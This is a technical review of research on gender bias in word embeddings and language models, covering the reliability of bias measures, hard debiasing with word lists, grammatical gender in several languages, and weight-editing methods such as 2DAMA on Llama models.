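Zhang and colleagues tested the ten defining pairs on the Google News embedding. They used each pair separately to label 320 professions male or female, then measured how well the labels agreed. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.45 when the labels were based on a profession's position between the two words of a pair, and 0.29 when they were based on neighbour-based bias. Switching from one pair to another moved a profession's position by more than one standard deviation 69% of the time.

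Small changes in spelling also affected the results. With the she–he pair, "surgeon" was labeled male and "surgeons" female. The labels from "gal" and "guy" had almost no agreement (0.03) with those from "Gal" and "Guy".

The measures were also unreliable for words with a gender in their meaning. Zhang and colleagues tested 26 animal words, such as "hen" and "rooster". With the pair she–he, one measure put 20 of them on the correct side, an agreement score of 0.54. Neighbour-based bias got 17 right with the same pair, and with woman–man it classified "bull" as female. Some of the words, such as "dog" and "lion", can refer to either sex, but the errors are still another reason not to build a gender-definitional list from words' positions.

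Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) reported more reassuring results in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*. They used 23 gendered word pairs, two kinds of embedding and three collections of text, and trained each embedding 32 times from different random starting points. Most bias scores were stable across training runs, though less so for rare words, and the different pairs gave mostly consistent scores.

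The two studies are compatible, because Du and colleagues assessed the pairs as a group. Their measure, Cronbach's alpha, rises with the number of pairs. If k pairs give scores with equal variance and an average correlation of r, then

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Du and colleagues counted 0.7 or more as acceptable. With 23 pairs, an average correlation of only 0.09 is enough to reach 0.7. Individual pairs can therefore give different results for "surgeon" while the average over all of them stays fairly steady. This is a good reason to pool pairs, as hard debiasing does, and to distrust any result based on she–he alone.

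Du and colleagues also compared three formulas for scoring a word: two based on its position between the words of a pair and one based on its neighbours. The formulas had low consistency by the researchers' measure, even though the scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.92. The formulas probably agree on roughly which words lean male or female and differ more on how strongly. A bias score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced it.

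### What this means for a debiased embedding

These studies measured bias and didn't remove it, but the consequence for debiasing follows from the arithmetic. Suppose that a program neutralises a word w along one direction, a, and a tester then measures it along another, b, both of length 1. Before rescaling, the component that remains is

w · b − (w · a)(a · b)

In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the directions given by two defining pairs had an average cosine of 0.5. If a word scored 0.2 on both directions, neutralising it along the first would still leave it at 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 on the second, half its original score. With a cosine of 0.81, which Dev and Phillips found between a direction from names and one from word pairs, only about 0.04 would remain. Hard debiasing guarantees a score of zero on only one direction, so testers should also use pairs that played no part in the debiasing.

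There is much less evidence on where to draw the line between definitional and neutral words. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the 2016 list with their own automatic choice, but their figures for the 2016 list are hard to believe. Wang and colleagues and Prost and colleagues both compared having exceptions with having none. All three studies compared very different lists. None reclassified only the doubtful words, such as "beard" and "diva", and repeated the tests, so we can learn little from them about how much those words matter.

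The effect of a borderline word should depend on how often it occurs in the text a program processes and on how the program uses the word. If the program predicts occupations from professional biographies, "beard" is unlikely to matter, but "nurse" would, since it is one of the occupations the program has to predict.

### Whether the list matters in use

In the work of Prost and colleagues on biographies, the choice of exceptions reversed the effect of debiasing: sparing the listed words widened the gap between women and men, and sparing none narrowed it. They also tested the two steps of the stronger version separately:

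| Change to the vectors | Average gap between women and men |
|---|---|
| None | 9.1 points |
| Gender component removed from every word, no equalising | 10.3 points |
| Pairs equalised only | 8.0 points |
| Both | 6.9 points |

Removing the gender component without equalising widened the gap, even with no words exempt, because "she" and "he" still differed in other ways that the network could use. In this experiment, equalising gave both words of a pair the same vector, so the network could not tell them apart. Compared with the version that used both steps, leaving out equalising widened the gap by 3.4 points, while exempting the listed words widened it by 5.0. An audit that varied only the list would therefore have missed the effect of the equality pairs. The results come from one dataset and one kind of network, and Prost and colleagues give no margins of error, so differences of a point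 or so could be due to chance.

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether a bias score for an embedding can predict bias in the application, which would make testing the application directly unnecessary. They made embeddings both less and more biased, scored each one with the Word Embedding Association Test, and then used the embedding to train programs that detect hate speech or work out whom a pronoun refers to.

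They found no relationship that held across tasks and types of embedding. The clearest one was a moderate correlation for the pronoun task with word2vec, but it disappeared with fastText, which builds vectors from parts of words. They left out hard debiasing because it leaves a word's neighbours largely in place, so they expected it to improve the score without changing the application. Their result is evidence against relying on the scores, but it does not test hard debiasing.

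Part of the weak relationship came from the choice of words. The association test used words about careers, mathematics and science, while the pronoun task used occupations such as "secretary". Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the comparison with 45 embeddings and added words from each application's data.

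| Words in the association test | Correlation with bias in the pronoun task | Correlation with gender bias in hate-speech detection |
|---|---|---|
| Standard sets | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Words from the application's data | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.14 to 0.33 |

The correlations are high partly because Katô and Miyao also used the matching words to make the embeddings more or less biased. Changing the vectors for jobs affected both a score based on jobs and a task about jobs. But the same approach didn't work for hate speech, perhaps because a hateful word doesn't always make a message hateful. Even embeddings with a score of zero left a gap of about 0.1 in the pronoun task, on a scale from 0 to 1. Katô and Miyao therefore advise against replacing the application test with the score.

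Research on language models has produced similar results. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a bias measure predicted bias in an application well until it used different data from the application test, when it explained only 2.5% of the variation. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) found that many bias measures for language models depend heavily on the chosen words and sentence templates, and they recommend testing applications instead. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes in its literature review that a model's bias score can change while its behaviour stays the same.

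### An audit procedure

Antoniak and Mimno recommend tracing where words came from, comparing them with alternatives and publishing them with reasons. For hard debiasing, that advice can become a four-step audit:

1. **Record the source and reason for each word.** Write down the criterion first, then note for every entry where it came from and why it qualifies. Do the same for the defining pairs and equality pairs. Check each entry for a missing counterpart, such as "soprano" for "baritone".

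2. **Have several people label the borderline words independently.** Report their agreement corrected for chance, κ = (p − e) / (1 − e), where p is the share of words on which they agree and e is the share expected by chance. Raw agreement is misleading when gendered words are rare. If two people each mark 1% of the words as gendered but never the same ones, they agree on 98% of the words, yet κ is about zero. Keep the words that divide the annotators as a separate group.

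3. **Rerun the debiasing with alternative lists.** Use one list that includes the disputed words, one that leaves them out and one that is empty. Then keep the list fixed and vary the defining pairs, for example by leaving out one at a time. Vary the equality pairs separately too. Changing only one of the three at a time makes it possible to tell which caused a difference.

4. **Test every version in the application.** For a CV screener, compare how often it wrongly rejects qualified women and qualified men. Train the program several times on each version, because results vary between runs. Katô and Miyao used ten runs per task to estimate this variation for their unmodified embeddings. If including the disputed words changes the gap by less than the normal variation between runs, the test gives no reason to prefer either list. If the change is larger, move the disputed words in smaller groups,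 such as anatomy or clothing, to find out which ones are responsible, and publish the results for both lists.

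## When gender depends on the language or the sentence

A fixed list of gender-definitional words suits English embeddings because few English nouns have a gender and each word has a single vector. In Spanish, every noun is masculine or feminine. In a language model, a word gets a different vector in each sentence, and the sentence can indicate a gender that the word doesn't have.

### Languages in which every noun has a gender

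The Spanish noun "mesa" (table) is grammatically feminine, so it appears with "la" and feminine adjectives, just as "mujer" (woman) does. Embedding programs therefore place "mesa" nearer to female words than its meaning warrants. Grammatical gender can also conflict with meaning. The German word "Mädchen" (girl) is neuter, and the Spanish word "persona" (person) is feminine whatever the person's gender.

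Bolukbasi and colleagues worked only on English and left languages with grammatical gender to later research. If "gendered by definition" means that the dictionary marks a noun as masculine or feminine, the Spanish list includes every noun, and none are neutralised. If it means that the noun specifies a person's gender, the list still exempts both "enfermero" (male nurse) and "enfermera" (female nurse), so any stereotype about nursing stays in their vectors.

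McCurdy and Serbetci (2020) found in *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* that grammatical gender affects word vectors more than stereotyped topics do. They suggest replacing every word in the training text with its dictionary form, which may weaken both effects. But a program that writes or translates Spanish has to use "la" with "mesa", so removing grammatical gender altogether is a poor solution there.

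### Separating grammar from meaning

In *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019) try to remove only the bias and keep grammatical gender. They calculated two directions in Spanish and French embeddings. For the first, they applied principal component analysis, as in 2016, to pairs such as "mujer" (woman) and "hombre" (man). They calculated the second, the grammatical gender direction, from about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns.

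Most of those nouns have no partner of the other gender, so there are no pairs to subtract. Zhou and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis instead, which finds the direction that best separates two labelled groups. This direction correctly predicted the grammatical gender of 92% of the Spanish nouns and 83% of the French nouns left out of the calculation.

The two directions had a cosine of 0.389. They overlap because a word like "mujer" is feminine in both grammar and meaning. To separate them, Zhou and colleagues subtracted the shared part:

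d_s = d_PCA − (d_PCA · d_g) d_g

Here d_PCA is the direction from the word pairs, d_g is the grammatical direction, and d_s is the paper's "semantic gender direction". Because d_s is at right angles to d_g, removing a word's component along d_s doesn't change its component along d_g.

The program then removes the semantic component from inanimate nouns such as "agua" (water). For occupations with two forms, it instead moves both forms until they are equally far from zero on opposite sides. If "enfermero" were at 0.1 and "enfermera" at −0.3, for example, adding 0.1 to both would move them to 0.2 and −0.2. This method treats the unequal distances from zero as bias, but not the gender difference between the two forms.

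Zhou and colleagues found that feminine occupation words were further from zero than masculine ones. They also found that, in vectors that placed Spanish and English in the same space, "lawyer" was closer to "abogado" (male lawyer) than to "abogada" (female lawyer).

The shift reduced the difference between the two forms' associations with gendered words from 3.69 to 0.31 in Spanish and from 2.34 to 0.24 in French. The method nearly guarantees this, because it makes the forms symmetrical along the direction that those gendered words define. A translation test is more informative. Given that "good" corresponds to the feminine "buena", the program had to find the Spanish word for "doctor", which should be "doctora". The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, so a perfect score is 1.

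| Spanish vectors | Masculine answers | Feminine answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Shifted | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Aligned with hard-debiased English, then shifted | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

The combined method narrowed the gap mostly by improving the feminine answers, though the masculine ones got slightly worse. A large gap remained.

The method requires several word lists instead of one: gendered pairs, thousands of nouns with their grammatical gender, and occupations with both masculine and feminine forms. Zhou and colleagues used 58 occupations in Spanish but only 23 in French, where some have a single form. They left out the nouns in which grammar and meaning are hardest to separate, such as "médecin" (doctor), which is grammatically masculine but can refer to a woman.

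Gonen and Goldberg's clustering test doesn't work for languages with grammatical gender either. Feminine nouns should cluster for grammatical reasons, so a high score wouldn't be evidence of stereotypes.

### The grammatical direction in language models

Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, extended this idea to language models. They collected nearly 6,000 inanimate nouns each for Spanish and French, and used both simple template sentences and sentences from Wikipedia as contexts. Four models, including versions of BERT for Spanish and French, produced a vector for each noun in its sentence.

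Xiao and Li then removed the grammatical direction from the vectors. They checked whether this eliminated the difference between masculine and feminine inanimate nouns, which is only grammatical, and largely preserved the difference between "profesor" and "profesora", which also indicates the person's gender. They tested this with 100 occupation pairs per language, none of which they had used to find the direction.

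| How they found the direction | Difference removed between inanimate nouns | Difference kept between occupation pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the average feminine vector from the average masculine one | 93.0% | 82.1% |
| Linear SVM | 76.7% | 79.5% |
| Linear discriminant analysis, as in 2019 | 44.2% | 86.9% |

The simplest method did best overall. With template sentences, it kept 92% of the occupation difference in the Spanish model BETO, but only 76% to 78% in the three models tested on French. Most pairs should therefore stay distinguishable, though less distinct than before.

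The percentages are unclear because the printed formulas measure what remains along the direction the program has just removed. Every word scores zero along that direction, so the formulas would give 100% removed and 0% kept. Xiao and Li must have measured something else, presumably the semantic gender direction, which they mention elsewhere.

They also conclude that template sentences work better than natural ones. When the nouns weren't weighted, templates removed slightly more grammatical gender in all six combinations of language and model. But on the score that combines both aims, Wikipedia sentences did better in three of the six.

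Keeping the occupation pairs apart also doesn't show that stereotypes are gone. "Enfermero" and "enfermera" could remain easy to tell apart while the feminine form stayed much further from zero, which is the imbalance Zhou and colleagues wanted to correct.

### Hard debiasing in Dutch and Swedish

Dutch and Swedish are closer to English in grammatical gender. Swedish has largely merged masculine and feminine nouns into one class, and Dutch is doing the same, especially in the Netherlands. Researchers could therefore try hard debiasing in both languages with translated word lists.

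In *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings*, Chávez Mulsa and Spanakis translated the gender-definitional words, defining pairs and equality pairs into Dutch, then tested six embeddings. They couldn't use the Dutch words for "he" and "she" as a defining pair because "zij" means both "she" and "they", so they used "man" and "vrouw" (woman) to measure which words leaned male or female.

Hard debiasing weakened the association between gender words and mathematics or arts in all six embeddings. In one, the effect size fell from 1.45 to 0.41. But hard debiasing hardly changed the association between personal names and career or family words, which fell by at most 0.15 in five embeddings and rose in the sixth. Such associations also survived in the English tests with names.

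In the clustering test, five of the six embeddings still scored at least 99.5% after debiasing. The other, fastText, scored 61.1% before debiasing and 60.5% afterwards, even though its association scores were high. A clustering score near chance is therefore weak evidence that an embedding has little gender bias, since k-means may have divided the words by something other than gender.

Chávez Mulsa and Spanakis warn against incomplete lists. A list translated from English is likely to omit words, because the target language may have some that English lacks. Swedish, for example, has a separate word, "farfar", for a father's father. Sahlgren and Olsson (2019), in *Gender Bias in Pretrained Swedish Embeddings*, included it among 486 gender-definitional words that they checked by hand. They used ten defining pairs and skipped the equalising step.

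They then compared the 100 most common female and male names with 14 typically female and 14 typically male occupations. The table gives the share of names that were closer on average to the male occupations.

| Vectors | Male names, before | Male names, after | Female names, before | Female names, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 91% | 88% | 99% | 95% |
| fastText | 4% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
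| ELMo | 96% | 99% | 49% | 26% |
| BERT | 37% | 0% | 76% | 97% |

Debiasing barely changed the results for the two word embeddings, which didn't match ordinary stereotypes even before debiasing. In word2vec, almost every name was nearer to the male occupations. In fastText, female names were nearer to the male occupations and male names were nearer to the female ones. Something other than gender, such as how often the job titles occur, may account for much of this.

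Sahlgren and Olsson fed single words, without a sentence, to two early language models, ELMo and BERT. ELMo's vectors became more stereotyped after debiasing. The debiasing method wasn't designed for vectors of this kind, so the result is a reason not to apply it to them unchanged, but it is little evidence of how well the method works on word embeddings.

The results of Sahlgren and Olsson's analogy test depend heavily on whether names count as gendered. They judged the 150 best "she"–"he" analogies themselves and counted those on which they agreed. In word2vec, the number of stereotyped analogies rose from 3 to 13 after debiasing, while appropriate ones fell from 97 to 52. Many of the original analogies were pairs of names, such as "Anna" and "Jakob". Neutralising the names pushed these pairs down the ranking, and other pairs took their places. Exempting names from neutralisation would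 probably have kept the stereotyped count low without changing any stereotypes.

The proof that two neutralised words can't form a she–he analogy requires "she" and "he" to differ only along the gender direction. Without equalising, the Swedish pronouns still differed in other ways, so pairs of neutralised words could stay in the ranking.

Translated lists of stereotyped words need checking too. In Zhou and colleagues' vectors, the gender leanings of English and Spanish occupation words correlated at only 0.45, and "chef" leaned in opposite directions in the two languages. Limisiewicz and colleagues point out that in 2021 women made up over 70% of doctors in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia but 36% in the United States. A list that treats "doctor" as stereotypically male may be wrong for the Baltic countries.

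### When the sentence states the gender

"Nurse" is neutral, but in "the nurse lost her keys", "her" most naturally implies that the nurse is a woman. A list of gendered words can't record this, because the gender applies only to that use of the word. Neutralising "nurse" in every sentence could remove information the writer supplied.

Where a language model stores information about gender depends on how it processes the sentence. BERT processes the whole sentence at once, so its vector for "nurse" can reflect a "her" that comes later. Models such as Llama process text from left to right, so their vector for "nurse" can't reflect a later "her". In "she is a nurse", both kinds of model could include the gender in the vector for "nurse" because "she" comes first.

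Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, tested whether a BERT model does so in Dutch. They trained one from scratch on 508 books, about 26 million words. To find its gender direction, they trained a linear SVM on the vectors of clearly gendered words in ordinary sentences. The SVM was more than 92% accurate at identifying the gender of words it hadn't seen.

Klein and colleagues then wrote 5,148 short sentences such as "De vrouw is een loodgieter" (the woman is a plumber) and checked which side of the gender direction the occupation's vector fell on. They counted a result as correct if the side matched the subject's gender. Accuracy was 82.5% when the sentence fitted the stereotype and 43.7% when it didn't.

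Some Dutch occupation words have a form with a female ending, such as "directrice" for a female director, and an unmarked form, such as "directeur". Many speakers use the unmarked form for everyone. Grouping the accuracy figures by word form shows that the subject mattered little.

| Occupation word | Vector on the female side, male subject | Vector on the female side, female subject |
|---|---|---|
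| Mostly male job, unmarked form | 7% | 9% |
| Mostly female job, unmarked form | 60% | 60% |
| Mostly male job, female ending | not tested | 83% |
| Mostly female job, female ending | not tested | 97% |

Changing the subject from a man to a woman moved the first figure by two percentage points and left the second unchanged. Both figures depended almost entirely on the occupation and its ending. In these sentences, BERT's vectors behaved almost like those of an ordinary word embedding, with the stereotype built into the word's vector.

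The vector for "vrouw" may still have contained the subject's gender, and a program that used the whole sentence might find it there. Klein and colleagues examined only the occupation's vector in the last layer, and their model, trained on 26 million words, is tiny by current standards. Their result is a reason not to assume that context corrects a stereotype, but it doesn't show how often newer models make this mistake.

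They also couldn't separate grammar from stereotype, because Dutch doesn't mark inanimate nouns as masculine or feminine, which Zhou and colleagues' method requires. They propose inventing occupations such as "blorateur" and "bloratrice". These have different endings but no history as men's or women's work, so researchers could use them to isolate the effect of the ending.

### Erasing stereotypes while keeping factual gender

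Limisiewicz and colleagues' method, 2DAMA, changes a language model's weights to remove stereotypes but keep factual gender. Like hard debiasing, it relies on distinguishing stereotyped words from definitional ones. But it uses those words as examples to find directions, instead of looking up every word on a list.

The method has four main steps:

1. Feed the model prompts such as "The salesperson laughed because", made by putting 219 occupations into 11 templates. The occupations come from the 2016 crowd ratings and have a stereotype but no gender by definition. Repeat this with 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen".
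2. At selected layers, find the output vectors that would make a gendered pronoun most likely, and identify the directions linked to them.
3. Compare how strongly each direction varies with the stereotyped examples and with the factual ones. Erase it using LEACE unless its link to factual gender is more than 20 times as strong as its link to stereotypes.
4. Build the erasure into the layer's weights, so that it applies to all later text.

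In one place, the paper reverses the rule in step 3, but its results fit the version given here. The factor of 20 comes from a setting of 0.05, chosen because removing stereotypes was the priority.

The paper counts 13 factual pairs, but a footnote lists 23. The footnote's list includes "hero" and "heroine" as well as "wizard" and "witch", which were also among the doubtful cases in 2016. A doubtful pair matters more here than a single entry did in hard debiasing, because it can affect which directions the program erases for every word.

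### Measuring the two signals

To find out whether the method worked, Limisiewicz and colleagues used occupations that weren't among the 219. Each had a stereotype score, x_s, and a factual score, x_f, both running from −1 for female to 1 for male. The outcome, y, was the probability that the model would continue a prompt with "he" minus the probability of "she". They then fitted

y = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b

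The coefficient a_s estimates how much the prediction changes with the stereotype when factual gender stays the same, and a_f estimates how much it changes with factual gender when the stereotype stays the same. The constant b is the preference for "he" when both scores are zero. The two coefficients must be fitted together because a word like "waitress" can score as female on both scales.

These results are for Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. 2DAMA extends an earlier method, DAMA, which has no special protection for factual gender.

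| Version of the model | Stereotype coefficient | Factual coefficient | Preference for "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.262 | 0.333 | 0.082 |
| DAMA | 0.069 | 0.090 | 0.144 |
| DAMA with LEACE | 0.084 | 0.157 | 0.082 |
| 2DAMA | 0.140 | 0.209 | 0.051 |

For a neutral occupation with the most male stereotype, 2DAMA reduces the lead of "he" from about 34 percentage points to 19. For a word that is female by definition but has no stereotype, the lead of "she" falls from 25 points to 16. 2DAMA cut the influence of stereotypes by 47%, but also cut that of factual gender by 37%.

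The protection also raises the stereotype coefficient. Compared with DAMA with LEACE, 2DAMA raised the factual coefficient by 0.052 and the stereotype coefficient by about as much, 0.056. In the larger Llama 2 13B, the factual coefficient rose by 0.047 and the stereotype coefficient by only 0.021.

Results were more favourable on a pronoun test. The original Llama 3 was 36.8 points more accurate on sentences that fitted occupational stereotypes than on those that didn't. DAMA with LEACE and 2DAMA roughly halved this gap, to 18.8 and 18.7 points, so retaining more factual gender information did not widen it. General ability declined somewhat, with accuracy on two sets of science questions falling from 67.1% to 63.5% and from 39.9% to 37.9%.

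### Why some factual gender disappears

Limisiewicz and colleagues proved that erasing stereotypes would leave factual gender untouched if the two signals lay in directions at right angles and were independent given the model's vectors. Real models don't meet these conditions. Both "king", which is male by definition, and "plumber", which is male by stereotype, make the model more likely to predict "he", so it makes sense that the model would process them partly in the same way.

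Measurements in Llama 2 13B confirm that stereotypes and factual gender overlap. In the 12 edited layers, 2DAMA erased about 99% of the covariance with stereotypes, but it also erased 54% to 69% of the covariance with factual gender. Stereotypes were weakly linked to hundreds of directions, while factual gender was concentrated in a few strongly linked ones. 2DAMA kept only 12 to 22 directions per layer. Raising the threshold would preserve more factual gender, but also more stereotypes.

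Part of the loss may come from the measure. The regression uses the difference between two probabilities, so both coefficients shrink if the edited model uses "he" and "she" less often. If their probabilities fell from 60% and 20% to 30% and 10%, the difference would halve even though "he" would still be three times as likely as "she". Comparing the ratio as well would show how much of the drop reflects weaker knowledge of gender.

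More recent research supports the explanation that the signals overlap. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, searched Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 7B for circuits, small parts of a network that can reproduce most of its behaviour on a task. They used prompts with factual cues, such as "The sister is nice, isn't", and stereotyped ones, such as "The nurse is nice, isn't". Circuits found with one kind of prompt often worked for the other. In Llama, a circuit that predicted gender from stereotypes fully reproduced the model's performance when the cue was a pronoun.

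Veloso and Schütze then switched off the neurons most important for stereotypes, and the models became much worse at predicting factual gender. Some bias tests did not show this damage, because a model that can no longer predict gender at all also gives fewer stereotyped answers. Any test of 2DAMA or a similar method should therefore include words that are gendered by definition, such as "king" and "sister", as well as words with only a stereotyped gender, such as "salesperson".

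Some loss may still be avoidable. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) tests SPLINCE, under the name SPLICE, with the same kind of regression. LEACE greatly reduced the models' reliance on factual gender, while SPLICE preserved or increased it. SPLICE is required to preserve a second signal, which is stricter than 2DAMA's threshold because 2DAMA can erase a direction even if it carries a good deal of factual gender.

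All these Llama models are older and much smaller than the leading models in use in late 2026, so the coefficients can't be taken as estimates for those. The method also needs a model's weights, which the developers of many leading models don't release.

### Translation and instructions about gender

In translation, gender can depend on both the language and the sentence. The English phrase "the doctor" is gender-neutral, but a German translation must use either "der Arzt" or "die Ärztin". If a later "she" refers to the doctor, the feminine form is correct, regardless of any stereotype about doctors.

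Limisiewicz and colleagues applied 2DAMA to ALMA-R 13B, a translation model. They measured how much better it translated occupations when the person's gender matched the stereotype, and how much better it translated them for men than for women.

| Target language and version | Advantage of stereotyped cases | Advantage of men over women |
|---|---|---|
| German, original | 30.5 | 3.7 |
| German, 2DAMA | 22.6 | 3.3 |
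| German, 2DAMA with more factual gender kept | 22.1 | −10.1 |
| Czech, original | 26.3 | 2.1 |
| Czech, 2DAMA | 18.0 | 14.6 |
| Czech, 2DAMA with more factual gender kept | 22.4 | 7.2 |

In Czech, 2DAMA reduced stereotyping but made the model much worse for women relative to men. Keeping more factual gender undid about half of that harm, but also about half of the reduction in stereotyping. In German, the same setting left women with a 10-point advantage. No single threshold worked for both languages, so users would have to choose one for each language and test for both kinds of error.

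Some newer methods express the choice as an instruction instead of a word list. *Acmite* (2026) presents a debiasing method for language models that includes a rule for rewriting answers that add irrelevant gender or assign roles by gender. Under this rule, "gender explicitly required by the task may remain." In one example, the original model made a CEO male and the CEO's assistant female without being told either person's gender, and the debiased model left both genders unspecified.

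A rule like this can handle "the nurse lost her keys", because it applies to what a particular text says. A person or another model must still decide when a task requires gender. A story about a king clearly does, but a medical question about a patient with ovarian cancer may not, and the instruction is no more helpful there than the 2016 list was.
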